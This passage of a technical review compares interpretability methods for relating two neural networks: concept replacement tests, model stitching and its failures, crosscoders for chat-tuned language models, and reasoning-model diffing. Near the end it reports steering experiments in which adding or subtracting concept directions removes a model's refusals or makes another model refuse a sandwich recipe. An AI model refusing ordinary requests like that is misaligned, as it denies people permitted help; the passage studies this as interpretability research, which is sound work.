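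In a network with nonlinear layers, an intervention can also change the output through a route that natural inputs never use, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They built a small network with three hidden units, one of which stayed inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to an input from class B changed the answer to A, as intended, but only by activating the normally inactive unit. The experiment seemed to confirm an account of how the network recognises class A, although class A inputs never activate that unit.

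Grant and colleagues add that the effect disappears if one first moves the altered activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a point between natural activations can itself be unnatural. Here the nearest point lies midway between the network's two class A activations, and its score under the network's own weights is exactly zero, so it doesn't count as class A either.

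A proposed remedy for unnatural activations applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. It adds a training penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the meaning it should have. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy on a Llama model while its altered activations moved closer to natural ones. On artificial data with ten classes, training with the penalty alone reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

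Grant and colleagues stress that smaller departures don't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways, and that the penalty also removes harmless departures. RSVC couldn't adopt it without redesign, because RSVC doesn't learn its concepts by intervening on the network. It could more easily use a check that they suggest:

1. Find the natural activations nearest to the altered one.
2. Work out which part of the altered activation lies outside the directions in which these neighbours vary.
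3. Add that part to many natural activations and see whether the output changes.

If the output stays the same, the departure is probably harmless, though it might still have an effect in a context the check didn't include. At a linear head, the part changes the logits by the same amount for every activation, so a single calculation is enough.

### Controls

Most of these doubts would be cheap to test. The published test includes only one of the relevant controls, the comparison with same-model predictions.

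| Control | Explanation that it could rule out | In the published test? |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model prediction | Rebuilding or ordinary regression error caused the change | Yes |
| Rebuilding without replacement | The decision had already changed before the test began | No |
| Random errors of equal size | Any error this large would have had the same effect | No |
| Shuffled coefficients | The source model's predictions contain nothing useful about the individual patch | No |
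| Mean values | The concept has little effect, however badly the source model predicts it | No |
| Joint replacement and the reverse test | Other concepts hide or exaggerate the effect | No |

To measure the effect of rebuilding without replacement, one can run the head on the original activations A and the rebuilt activations UW and compare the predicted classes. Kondapaneni and colleagues report the distance between A and UW but not how often the predicted class changes, so readers can't tell how many of the tested decisions match those the network makes on A.

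One way to test against random errors is to add noise to the same-model predictions, with the same spread as the differences between them and the cross-model predictions. If the noise changed as many classes as the cross-model predictions did, the effect would depend on the size of the errors rather than their pattern. Another way is to move the rebuilt activation the same distance in a different direction. A random direction in 768 dimensions would probably be nearly orthogonal to the head's weights and change the output little, so the concept would pass that comparison easily. The directions of the other nine concepts would make a harder comparison.

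Shuffling gives each patch the coefficient that the regression predicted for a different patch. The values keep their average and spread but lose their connection with the image. If the correct predictions disturbed the output as much as the shuffled ones, the source model would be contributing nothing useful about that concept. (Shuffling only the errors, as suggested earlier for the linear head, tests whether the errors fall on fragile decisions.)

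Replacing every coefficient with the concept's mean would probably be the most informative addition. A regression that has learned nothing predicts the mean, so this replacement shows roughly how much the output would change if the source model provided no information. It also separates two reasons why cross-model predictions might have little effect on the output. If the mean has little effect too, variation in the concept hardly matters to the decision. If the mean changes the output a lot, the concept matters and the source model predicts it well.

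When errors are small and unrelated to the head's confidence, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error. For the ResNets, a least-squares prediction with a correlation of 0.8 should then cause about 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the divergence caused by using the mean, provided that the same-model predictions are nearly exact. A much higher figure would suggest that the source model's errors fall on patches where the target model is least certain.

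## What does swapping a whole layer between models show?

The replacement test changes one coefficient and keeps the other nine. Model stitching, an older method, feeds the source model's entire activation into the target model's later layers in place of the target's own. Later experiments showed that the combined network can classify well even when the two models represent their inputs very differently.

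### How to stitch two networks

With MAE as the source model and DINO as the target model, stitching takes five steps:

1. Cut both networks after the chosen layer, and keep the early part of MAE and the late part of DINO.
2. Freeze both parts, so that further training can't change their weights.
3. Put a small trainable layer between them, usually a linear map.
4. Train only this connecting layer, on labelled images, until the combined network classifies them as well as it can.
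5. Measure the combined network's accuracy on new images and compare it with DINO's own accuracy.

A small loss in accuracy, or none, counts as evidence that the two models are compatible at that layer.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) credits Lenc and Vedaldi with introducing the method in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it in 2021 to compare networks that had the same architecture but differed in random seed or training. They connected only corresponding layers and found little loss of accuracy, which seemed to support the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

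Stitching and concept replacement both put information from one model into another, but they differ in almost every other respect:

| | Concept replacement | Model stitching |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One concept coefficient | The whole activation |
| What the connection learns to produce | The target model's real coefficients | The correct class |
| Comparison | The same test with same-model predictions | The target model's own accuracy |
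| Sign of similarity | The output hardly changes | Accuracy stays high |

The difference in what the connection learns matters most at the penultimate layer. Suppose the target model has a linear head, z = aV + b. With a connecting layer T, the combined network computes z = a₂TV + b, where a₂ is the source model's activation. If the columns of V are linearly independent, some choice of T makes TV equal to any given table of weights. The columns can be independent whenever an activation has at least as many numbers as there are classes. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 numbers for 1,000 ImageNet classes. Training the connecting layer then amounts to training a new linear classifier on the source model's activations, unrestricted by the target model's weights. High accuracy therefore shows only that the source model separates the classes well, since the same accuracy would be possible if the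 target model had learned a completely different task.

At earlier layers, the target model's remaining layers restrict the result, because the connecting layer has to produce output they can process. How much they restrict it has to be measured.

### Stitching distant layers

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, expected each layer of one network to be compatible with one or two layers at a similar depth in another. They trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and each network was more than 90% accurate. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the source network to every block of the target network.

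Accuracy was high, around 90%, whenever the source layer was proportionally at least as deep in its network as the target layer was in its own. So a late layer of one network could replace nearly any earlier layer of another. If accuracy measured similarity, a late layer would have to be similar to nearly all earlier layers.

Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations, which could both be true. The late layer may keep all the information that matters for the class, in which case the connecting layer only has to pass it on. Or the connecting layer may produce activations unlike any the target model normally has that still lead to the right class. These would be unnatural activations of the kind discussed in the previous section.

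To test the second explanation, they trained other connecting layers to reproduce the target model's activations without class labels. As expected, the layers trained on labels usually produced activations further from the real ones. But the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, so they drew no firm conclusion.

The layers trained to match activations also did not reach high accuracy, even after 30 passes through the data, compared with 4 for the others. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this training gave the layers no information about which parts of the activation matter for the task. Squared error was a poor guide to the quality of concept reconstructions for a similar reason.

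They also stitched untrained networks as a control. If a connecting layer could get high accuracy from random weights, it would be learning the task itself. Accuracy was low except for a few combinations near the beginning or end of the networks, where there was little random processing to undo. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from an untrained network to measure unwanted learning by the connecting layer.

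### Colours, digits and random noise

The clearest evidence that stitching can mislead comes from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained ResNet-18s on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. A "digit" model learned to identify the digit while the colours were random, so it had to rely on shape. A "colour" model was trained on random digits labelled by background colour. A third kind of model learned from plain patches of colour.

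They then stitched the models on images in which each digit always had the same colour, so either colour or shape was enough to classify them correctly. The digit model alone was 97.8% accurate on these images. Accuracy was 99.9% with the early layers of the colour model stitched in before the first block, and equally high with those of the model trained on plain colour patches. By the usual standard, the two models that rely on colour are fully compatible with the one that relies on shape.

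Researchers have also used stitching to decide which of two representations is better, but the results in these experiments contradict each other. Stitching the plain-colour model into the digit model raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, which suggests that the plain-colour model has the better representation. The reverse stitch raised accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which suggests the opposite. Even stitching the digit model to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%. The connecting layer probably learned to use traces of colour that the digit model's early layers let through.

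The same kind of leak could explain the main result, since the colour model might also pass on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a test with no digits in the inputs. They stitched a plain-colour model into a model trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the connection using only plain colour patches. The greyscale model was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the combination was 100% accurate at every layer they tried.

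In another experiment they left out the source model as well. They drew a random vector for each class, added noise to make thousands of copies, and fed the copies through a connecting layer into the target model. They did this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also stitched together real networks that had learned very different things. One could recognise ten kinds of birdsong from pictures of the sound. Another had learned from Stylized ImageNet, a set of altered photographs whose local texture no longer indicates the class, so a model has to rely on shape.

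| Source | Target model | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before last layer | Target model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The algebra above predicts the 100% for random clusters before the last layer. The 96.6% before the third block is more surprising, because several nonlinear blocks follow it. But stitching often failed at early layers, and the Stylized model never reached the ImageNet model's accuracy. Smith and colleagues attribute this mostly to the Stylized model's weaker performance on its own task, which leaves its classes less clearly separated. They also set a demanding standard, the target model's accuracy on its own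 task. Even this pair would have passed if the standard had been the ImageNet model's 7% accuracy on Stylized images.

They conclude that stitching works largely when the source model's activations form a well-separated cluster for each class, whatever the clusters are based on. Two further experiments fit this account. When they stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, the later layers still gave full accuracy. When they widened the random clusters, accuracy fell, though only from 99.7% to 96.0%.

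One can object that nobody would normally stitch a birdsong classifier to photographs, and Smith and colleagues accept that these experiments depart from the usual procedure, in which both models have learned the task used for stitching. The experiment with matching colours and digits is closer to normal practice, since either model could have come from training on that data. Its result is therefore more worrying for anyone comparing two ordinary classifiers.

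The control with untrained networks doesn't solve the problem. It would rightly cast doubt on the colour-patch result, because plain colour patches remained perfectly separable after passing through an untrained ResNet-18, and stitching that network into the greyscale digit model also gave 100% accuracy. But the control doesn't apply to random clusters, which aren't the output of any network, and it can miss a trained model that relies on the wrong cue, since such a model can do much better than an untrained one. Making the connecting layer sparser isn't dependable either. With a mild l1 penalty, a colour model still stitched into a digit model with at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy at some layers, but they also made a model fail when stitched to itself.

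### Testing what the source model ignores

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a fix for stitching based on which differences between inputs have little effect on a model's activations. For example, a model that classifies colour gives nearly the same activation for a red 3 and a red 8, while a model that classifies digits gives very different ones. Ordinary stitching can't reveal this difference between the models if every red image in the data is a 3.

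The method creates the missing images. For each training image x, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels over 200 steps until the source model's activation is almost the same as for x. The resulting image, x′, may look nothing like x. The connecting layer is then trained on these artificial images, and the test uses ordinary ones.

The training objective has to involve the target model's own response to x′. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried three such objectives:

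- **Soft label matching** makes the combined network's class probabilities match the target model's.
- **Direct matching** makes the connecting layer's output match the target model's activation at that layer.
- **Functional latent alignment** matches that activation and also the activations at later layers, up to the penultimate one.

The reason this works is easiest to see with direct matching. Let f be the early part of the source model, g the early part of the target model and T the connecting layer. Training makes T(f(x′)) close to g(x′). Since f(x′) and f(x) are almost equal, T(f(x)) will also be close to g(x′). The test requires T(f(x)) to be close to g(x), which is possible only if g(x′) and g(x) are close. So the method checks whether images with almost the same activation in the source model also have similar activations in the target model. Ordinary labels can't provide this check,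 because x and x′ have the same label and almost the same source activation.

In the main experiment, the target model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The source models were the target model itself, a copy with a different random seed, a network pretrained without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel pattern indicated the class. The pixel-trained network did little better than chance on ordinary images. Ordinary stitching nevertheless gave high agreement with the target model in the deep layers for all four source models, under all three objectives. With the artificial images, agreement for the pixel-trained network quickly fell to chance under all three objectives, while the other source models lost less agreement the more closely their training resembled the target model's.

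A second experiment tested whether the connecting layer would pick up a cue that neither model had learned. The source model was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the target model on CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues added the pixel patterns only when they trained the connecting layer, then moved the patterns to the wrong classes and measured how much agreement fell. Under ordinary stitching, agreement fell with every objective, including direct matching, which uses no labels. With the artificial images, the drop was often close to zero.

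Ordinary stitching had suggested that normal classifiers are similar to classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The repaired test showed clear differences between the two kinds, and the highest agreement was between pairs of resistant models.

Low agreement in this test is harder to interpret than the colour example suggests. The artificial images start as noise, and two normal classifiers may respond differently to them because of quirks that never matter for photographs. With soft label matching, a large vision transformer did not stitch well even to itself, so the method failed a basic check in that case. Athanasiadis and colleagues found no objective that was best for every architecture, and they note that there is no independent standard of similarity for judging the scores. Still, the test separates models that ordinary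 stitching fails to distinguish, so a low score is at least a reason to check whether the models rely on different cues.

### Exchanging information in both directions

Stitching also discards the target model's entire activation, so the connecting layer only has to produce one workable activation for each answer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) proposes exchanging only the part of the activation that affects behaviour.

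The method learns a rotation matrix Q (with a scale factor) for each model. The rotation rearranges an activation a into a vector Qa, whose first few values should contain the behaviourally relevant information and whose remaining values should contain everything else. To transfer information from model 2 to model 1, it takes the first few values of Q₂a₂, combines them with the remaining values of Q₁a₁, and reverses the rotation:

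new a₁ = Q₁⁻¹(first values of Q₂a₂, remaining values of Q₁a₁)

Model 1 then continues from the new activation. Training adjusts both rotations so that the model's output matches what should follow from the transferred information. The loss is an average over four kinds of transfer: from each model to the other, and within each model from one input to another. The within-model transfers help the rotations separate relevant from irrelevant information. The score is the share of correct answers on new transfers in the direction that works worst.

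Grant tested this mostly on small networks that count. A network reads between 1 and 20 symbols, then a trigger, and must then produce the same number of responses. If one network has counted 3 and another 7, transferring the count from the first to the second should make the second respond as if it had counted 3.

For pairs of recurrent networks, which update a single activation as they read, the method transferred behaviour with as few as 4 of the activation's 128 dimensions. A stitching layer transferred it almost perfectly with only 2. Grant takes this as a sign that stitching is too permissive. A stitching layer can use information in the source model that has no effect on the source model's own behaviour, and can ignore natural variation in the target model's activations.

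The method also found differences that other comparisons missed or understated. Transfer between recurrent networks and transformers worked poorly at the hidden layer because the transformers recompute the count at every step instead of storing it. Similarity scores for whole layers did not reveal this difference. Recurrent networks trained on variants of the task, such as rounding the count to a multiple of 3, each had a number that could be swapped between their own activations, but it transferred less well to networks trained on the original task. In a small test on language models, information transferred better between models fine-tuned on toxic text than between those models and ones fine-tuned on non-toxic text. Transfer among the non-toxic models was no better than transfer between them and the toxic models.

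The replacement test makes important concepts look unimportant if both models share them. Transfer between different inputs avoids this weakness. In Grant's method, a shared variable has to change the output in a predictable way, so someone has to know what the correct change would be. This is easy for a count, but there is no rule for what DINO should output when a photograph of a magpie is given a blue jay's tail coefficient.

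Two-way exchange doesn't necessarily solve the problem of colours and digits either. If every red image is a 3, a rotation might match the colour model's "red" to the digit model's "3", and the exchange could work in both directions. Grant's experiments don't include such a pair of models. The artificial images of Athanasiadis and colleagues are better than Grant's method for detecting different cues, but Grant's method is better for testing whether both models use the information.

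### Correlated cues in concept replacement

RSVC's regression avoids the crudest failures of stitching because it learns to predict coefficients without class labels and works within one class at a time. Nearly all the patches for the tail concept come from images classified as blue jays, so knowing the class doesn't help to predict which patches show a tail. If MAE's activations were a random cluster for each class, a stitch could still be perfect, but the regression could do no better than predict the mean tail coefficient for every patch, and concept similarity would be about zero.

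However, the regression can still use a cue that accompanies the concept within the class. Suppose half of the blue jay patches show a tail and have a coefficient of 1, while the others have 0. Suppose also that MAE has no signal for tails but a perfect one for branches, which appear in 90% of the patches with a tail and 10% of those without. The regression (ignoring its penalty) would predict 0.9 for patches with a branch and 0.1 for the rest. Concept similarity would be 0.80, the same as the average between DINO and MAE. The predictions would be off by only 0.1 on nine patches in ten, so a replacement would usually leave DINO's output almost unchanged, and MAE would seem to have a fairly good tail concept.

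Testing on held-out patches doesn't reveal this, because branches appear with tails there too. The risk is realistic, because direct matching picked up an accidental cue without any labels in the second experiment of Athanasiadis and colleagues. ResNet-50's barbell concept may be a natural example. Kondapaneni and colleagues could spot the substitute cue only because weight plates sometimes appeared without hands.

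The remedy from that experiment would apply here with little change. One could edit the photographs so that some show a tail without a branch and others a branch without a tail, then run both models on them. If the coefficients predicted from MAE followed the branches while DINO's actual coefficients followed the tails, the high similarity would come from tails and branches appearing together in the original photographs, not from a shared concept.

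## What have replacement tests found in language models?

Stitching and the RSVC test can both show that information from one model's activations affects another model's output, but neither identifies the concepts that make two models answer differently. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying such concepts in two language models in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They changed some of the concepts in one model's activations and measured how close its output came to the other model's predictions.

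The two models were versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The base model was trained to continue text, and the chat model was a copy of it trained further to answer users' messages.

### One coefficient, two directions

To find the concepts, Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder, a method that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces one activation per token. Let a be the base model's activation for a token and a′ the chat model's activation for the same token. The crosscoder computes a single coefficient for concept j from both:

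fⱼ = max(0, a·eⱼ + a′·e′ⱼ + cⱼ)

where eⱼ, e′ⱼ and cⱼ are learned weights. It then rebuilds each activation with its own set of directions:

a ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ + b and a′ ≈ Σ fⱼd′ⱼ + b′

In RSVC, a difference between two models appears as a badly predicted coefficient. A crosscoder gives both models the same coefficient, so a difference has to appear in the directions. If a concept doesn't help to rebuild the base model's activations, training should shrink its base direction dⱼ to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions:

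Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖))

Δ is 0.5 when the directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a concept "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9. They trained their crosscoders on layer 13 of 26, with 73,728 concepts, about 100 of which were active on a typical token.

### False "unique" concepts

The base model may have a concept even if the concept's base direction has length zero. The original crosscoder uses an l1 penalty to keep the number of active concepts low, and the penalty for each concept is fⱼ × (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖). Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can cause concepts to be wrongly labelled chat-only in two ways.

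In **complete shrinkage**, the penalty reduces the base direction to zero even though the base model's activations contain the concept. In an invented example, a concept with a coefficient of 1 contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. If the training loss is the squared error plus 0.8 times the length of each direction, the loss is lowest when the chat direction has length 0.6 and the base direction has length 0. Δ is then 1, so the concept is labelled chat-only. The real contributions would give a Δ of 0.8, which is too low for that label. The base model's contribution of 0.4 becomes part of its reconstruction error.

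In **latent decoupling**, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. If each direction has length 1 and each coefficient is 1, the penalty is 2 for both the shared concept and the split pair, so training doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only concept whose directions were nearly the same. In 60% of the pairs, the two concepts were mostly active in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept.

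To check the labels, they developed **latent scaling**, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only concept the base model's activations contain. It keeps the concept's coefficients and chat direction and finds the one multiplier β that fits them best to the base activations:

β minimises Σ ‖βfⱼd′ⱼ − a‖²

The sum is over tokens. Repeating the calculation with the chat model's activations gives β′, and the final measure is the ratio ν = β/β′. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For example, suppose a concept for refusing requests is active on 100 tokens. If the chat model's activations contain it on all 100 and the base model's activations contain it at the same strength on 70, ν is 0.7.

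Latent scaling can also identify why a label is false. Fitting the concept to the base model's reconstruction error detects complete shrinkage, because the error contains the missing contribution. Fitting it to the base model's reconstruction detects latent decoupling, because the reconstruction already includes the contribution through other concepts.

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder without the l1 penalty. This version, called BatchTopK, keeps only the strongest coefficients in each batch of tokens and sets the others to zero. Training no longer penalizes a short base direction, so there is no pressure to shrink it to zero. Splitting a shared concept uses two of the limited number of nonzero coefficients instead of one, so training tends to avoid it. The table counts a label as false if ν is above 0.6.

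| Fine-tuned model | Labelled unique, l1 | False | Labelled unique, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK made no false labels in the last two comparisons only because it labelled no concepts as unique. It favours shared concepts because a concept that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it is chosen over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

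Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that ordinary crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because concepts common to both models take up the available places in the dictionary, while the rare concepts that drive the new behaviour add little to the reconstruction. Their version adds a training loss for the difference between the two models' activations and reserves 80% of the dictionary for unshared concepts. In tests on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, adding or subtracting the directions of the top-ranked concepts changed the behaviour that the fine-tuning had introduced. The method outperformed other methods based on sparse dictionaries but only matched those that don't use one.

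### The replacement test on Gemma

To find out whether the chat-specific concepts affect the output, Minder and colleagues moved them from the chat model into the base model's activations. The test has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same conversation and take their activations at layer 13.
2. Compute the shared coefficients with the crosscoder.
3. Choose a set of concepts and, in the base model's activations, replace each one's base contribution fⱼdⱼ with its chat contribution fⱼd′ⱼ.
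4. Feed the altered activations into the chat model's remaining layers.
5. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unaltered chat model.

(The formula printed in the paper only adds the chat contributions. But the paper's description of the result for all concepts implies that the test also removes the base contributions. For a concept with no base direction, the two versions are the same.)

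They used 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and answers written by the chat model. They averaged the divergence over full answers, and separately over tokens 2 to 10, because chat-tuning has its largest effect near the beginning of an answer. The average over those nine tokens was more than three times the average over full answers.

Replacing all the concepts in the base model's activation reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the nine early tokens, compared with replacing none. The l1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they captured about the same amount of the difference between the models.

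Much of the difference between the two models lay outside the concepts. Minder and colleagues also left the base model's concepts unchanged and replaced only its reconstruction error with the chat model's. Over full answers, this reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing all the concepts did. On the early tokens, it did more than twice as badly as replacing the concepts. The dictionaries therefore seem to capture how the chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues one.

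They then tested whether the most chat-specific concepts had the largest effect. They took the 3,176 concepts with the highest Δ from the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them by Δ into a higher and a lower half. Replacing the higher half, which is about 2% of the dictionary, reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, while replacing the lower half reduced it by 6%.

The same ranking by Δ failed for the l1 crosscoder, where the higher half of the concepts did about as well as the lower half or worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same 3,176 concepts by latent scaling instead, the higher half almost matched the BatchTopK result. The l1 crosscoder had found concepts that mattered, but ranking by Δ didn't separate them from the false ones.

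The comparison is a little unfair to the l1 crosscoder. All of its 3,176 concepts have a Δ of at least 0.9, but only 134 of the BatchTopK concepts do. The BatchTopK ranking therefore covers a wider range of Δ, which makes it easier to separate important concepts from unimportant ones. Still, latent scaling separated them within the l1 set, so those concepts did differ in a way that Δ failed to capture.

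Part of the gap between 50% and 6% also follows from arithmetic. If a concept has the same direction in both models, replacing one contribution with the other changes nothing. A concept with a high Δ has very unequal directions, so replacing it tends to move the activation further. Minder and colleagues matched the two halves by number of concepts, not by how far replacing them moved the activation. A control that moves the activation equally far, like the random errors suggested for RSVC, would show how much of the effect depends on which concepts are replaced.

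The effect of a replacement also depends on which tokens it is applied to. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only concepts were active mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. In another test, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's whole activation on template tokens and the base model's activation everywhere else. This worked as well as replacing the most chat-specific half of the concepts on every token, or slightly better.

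*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) supports the same conclusion for other fine-tuned models. The study replaces a model's KV cache, the stored results it uses to refer back to earlier tokens, and scores the output from 0 (identical to the base model's) to 1 (identical to the fine-tuned model's). For two groups of behaviours, which the study calls conventions and dispositions, the base model scored only 0.02 to 0.17 when given the fine-tuned model's cache for everything up to the end of the user's prompt. Nearly all of the shift towards the fine-tuned model's output came at the last template tokens, just before the answer.

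### Does the Gemma test predict a difference in behaviour?

The Gemma test comes closer to this than RSVC does because it compares the output with the chat model's real predictions. RSVC counts any difference between the two runs as an effect. In the Gemma test, a set of concepts reduces the divergence only if it moves the output towards the chat model's output, and a large effect in the wrong direction would increase the divergence.

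But the starting point in Minder and colleagues' experiment is a run that passes the base model's layer-13 activations through the chat model's later layers, which chat-tuning has already changed. The 78% is therefore a share of the divergence caused by using the base model's activations at layer 13, not of the whole difference between the two models' outputs. The experiment didn't include a run through the base model's later layers.

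The crosscoder computes its coefficients from both models' activations, so the altered activation already contains information from the chat model's run on the same text. The test therefore isn't a forecast either, whereas RSVC's cross-model prediction uses only the source model's activations. The 59% and 78% partly measure how well the crosscoder reconstructs the chat model's activations, since a perfect reconstruction of both models' activations would reproduce the chat model's output exactly.

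The test also used conversations fixed in advance, in which the altered model predicted each next token of an answer the chat model had already written. The altered model never continued from its own output, so the test can't show whether its answers would have read like the chat model's.

A lower KL divergence also needn't mean that the models behave more alike in ways people care about. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence relative to the models' uncertainty, and compared short continuations from those points. The differences were mostly superficial. For example, one model set out options under headings while the other used bold text. Some of the 78% could come from such formatting differences.

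The replacement results also come from one middle layer of one pair of small, closely related models. The chat model started as a copy of the base model, so most of its concepts probably have similar directions in both. Minder and colleagues repeated the check for false labels on four other pairs, but they report the replacement test only for Gemma. They repeated that test with the l1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of other conversations, whose answers came from different models, and found the same trends.

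### Larger and unrelated models

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, ran a similar experiment at every layer of a larger model and let the altered model write its own answers. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning. They replaced the reasoning model's MLPs (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time) with the base model's. Next to each MLP they added an adapter, a sparse network trained to reproduce the changes made by fine-tuning. The adapters' features serve as the concepts.

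They measured how often each version's most probable next token differed from the reasoning model's, which is 100% minus the match accuracy:

| Version | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with adapters | 9.2% to 13.6% |
| The same, with retrained MLPs instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added on mathematics and science tests. This is partly to be expected, because Hu and colleagues trained the adapters to reproduce the reasoning model's outputs.

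Hu and colleagues' experiment on hesitation is stronger evidence about particular features. Reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider. The experiment traced this habit to two groups of adapter features, which together contain about 5,600 of the 229,000. One group makes hesitation words more likely, and the other is active on template tokens. Removing both groups reduced the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

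Hu and colleagues also ran the test in the opposite direction. In the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs, which almost never wrote "wait", adding only the template group raised the rate to 0.2, and adding only the hesitation-word group raised it to 1.5. Adding both raised it to 8.2, far more than the two separate increases combined. If tested alone, the template group would have looked nearly irrelevant. RSVC can have the same problem when it replaces one concept at a time. Even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than the selected ones. The size of the hesitation-word group's effect is less surprising, because Hu and colleagues chose those features for promoting words such as "wait".

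Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used models with up to 32 billion parameters and generated the text with the base model. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, from a reasoning model's activations. For each kind, they trained a direction that could be added to the base model's activations to produce that step. The reasoning model ran alongside the base model, and wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activation determined which direction to add.

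For four models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), this closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems. The largest of these pairs improved from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and the reasoning model itself scored 97.2%. For models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, the figure was only 11%. (The individual results average about 8.5% for the four imitation-trained models, and 11% only if one includes a fifth model that had both kinds of training.)

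Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation could also mean their method failed to find the right directions. Their controls are better than those in the RSVC test. When they replaced the trained directions with random ones of the same length, accuracy fell below that of the base model. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. But the reasoning model still determined which step to use and when, so the base model couldn't reproduce the behaviour on its own.

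Unlike the experiments above, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models of unrelated origin: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Its crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so a concept in Qwen's part can't help rebuild Llama's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the concepts by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a concept's direction while the model generates text.

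One concept in Qwen's part concerned agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the concept's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, steering in both directions shifted Qwen's agreement with the party, as rated by another language model, but had almost no effect on Llama. Steering with a concept for American exceptionalism in Llama's part shifted Llama's ratings, while Qwen's stayed at the lowest possible value. In GPT-OSS-20B, an unexpected concept controlled refusals over copyright, and adding its direction made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe.

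Steering is weaker evidence than replacement about what causes a natural difference in behaviour, because the researcher chooses how much of the direction to add, and this may be far more than the model ever produces by itself. Subtracting a direction is more convincing if a normal refusal then disappears, because this suggests that the refusal depended on that direction.

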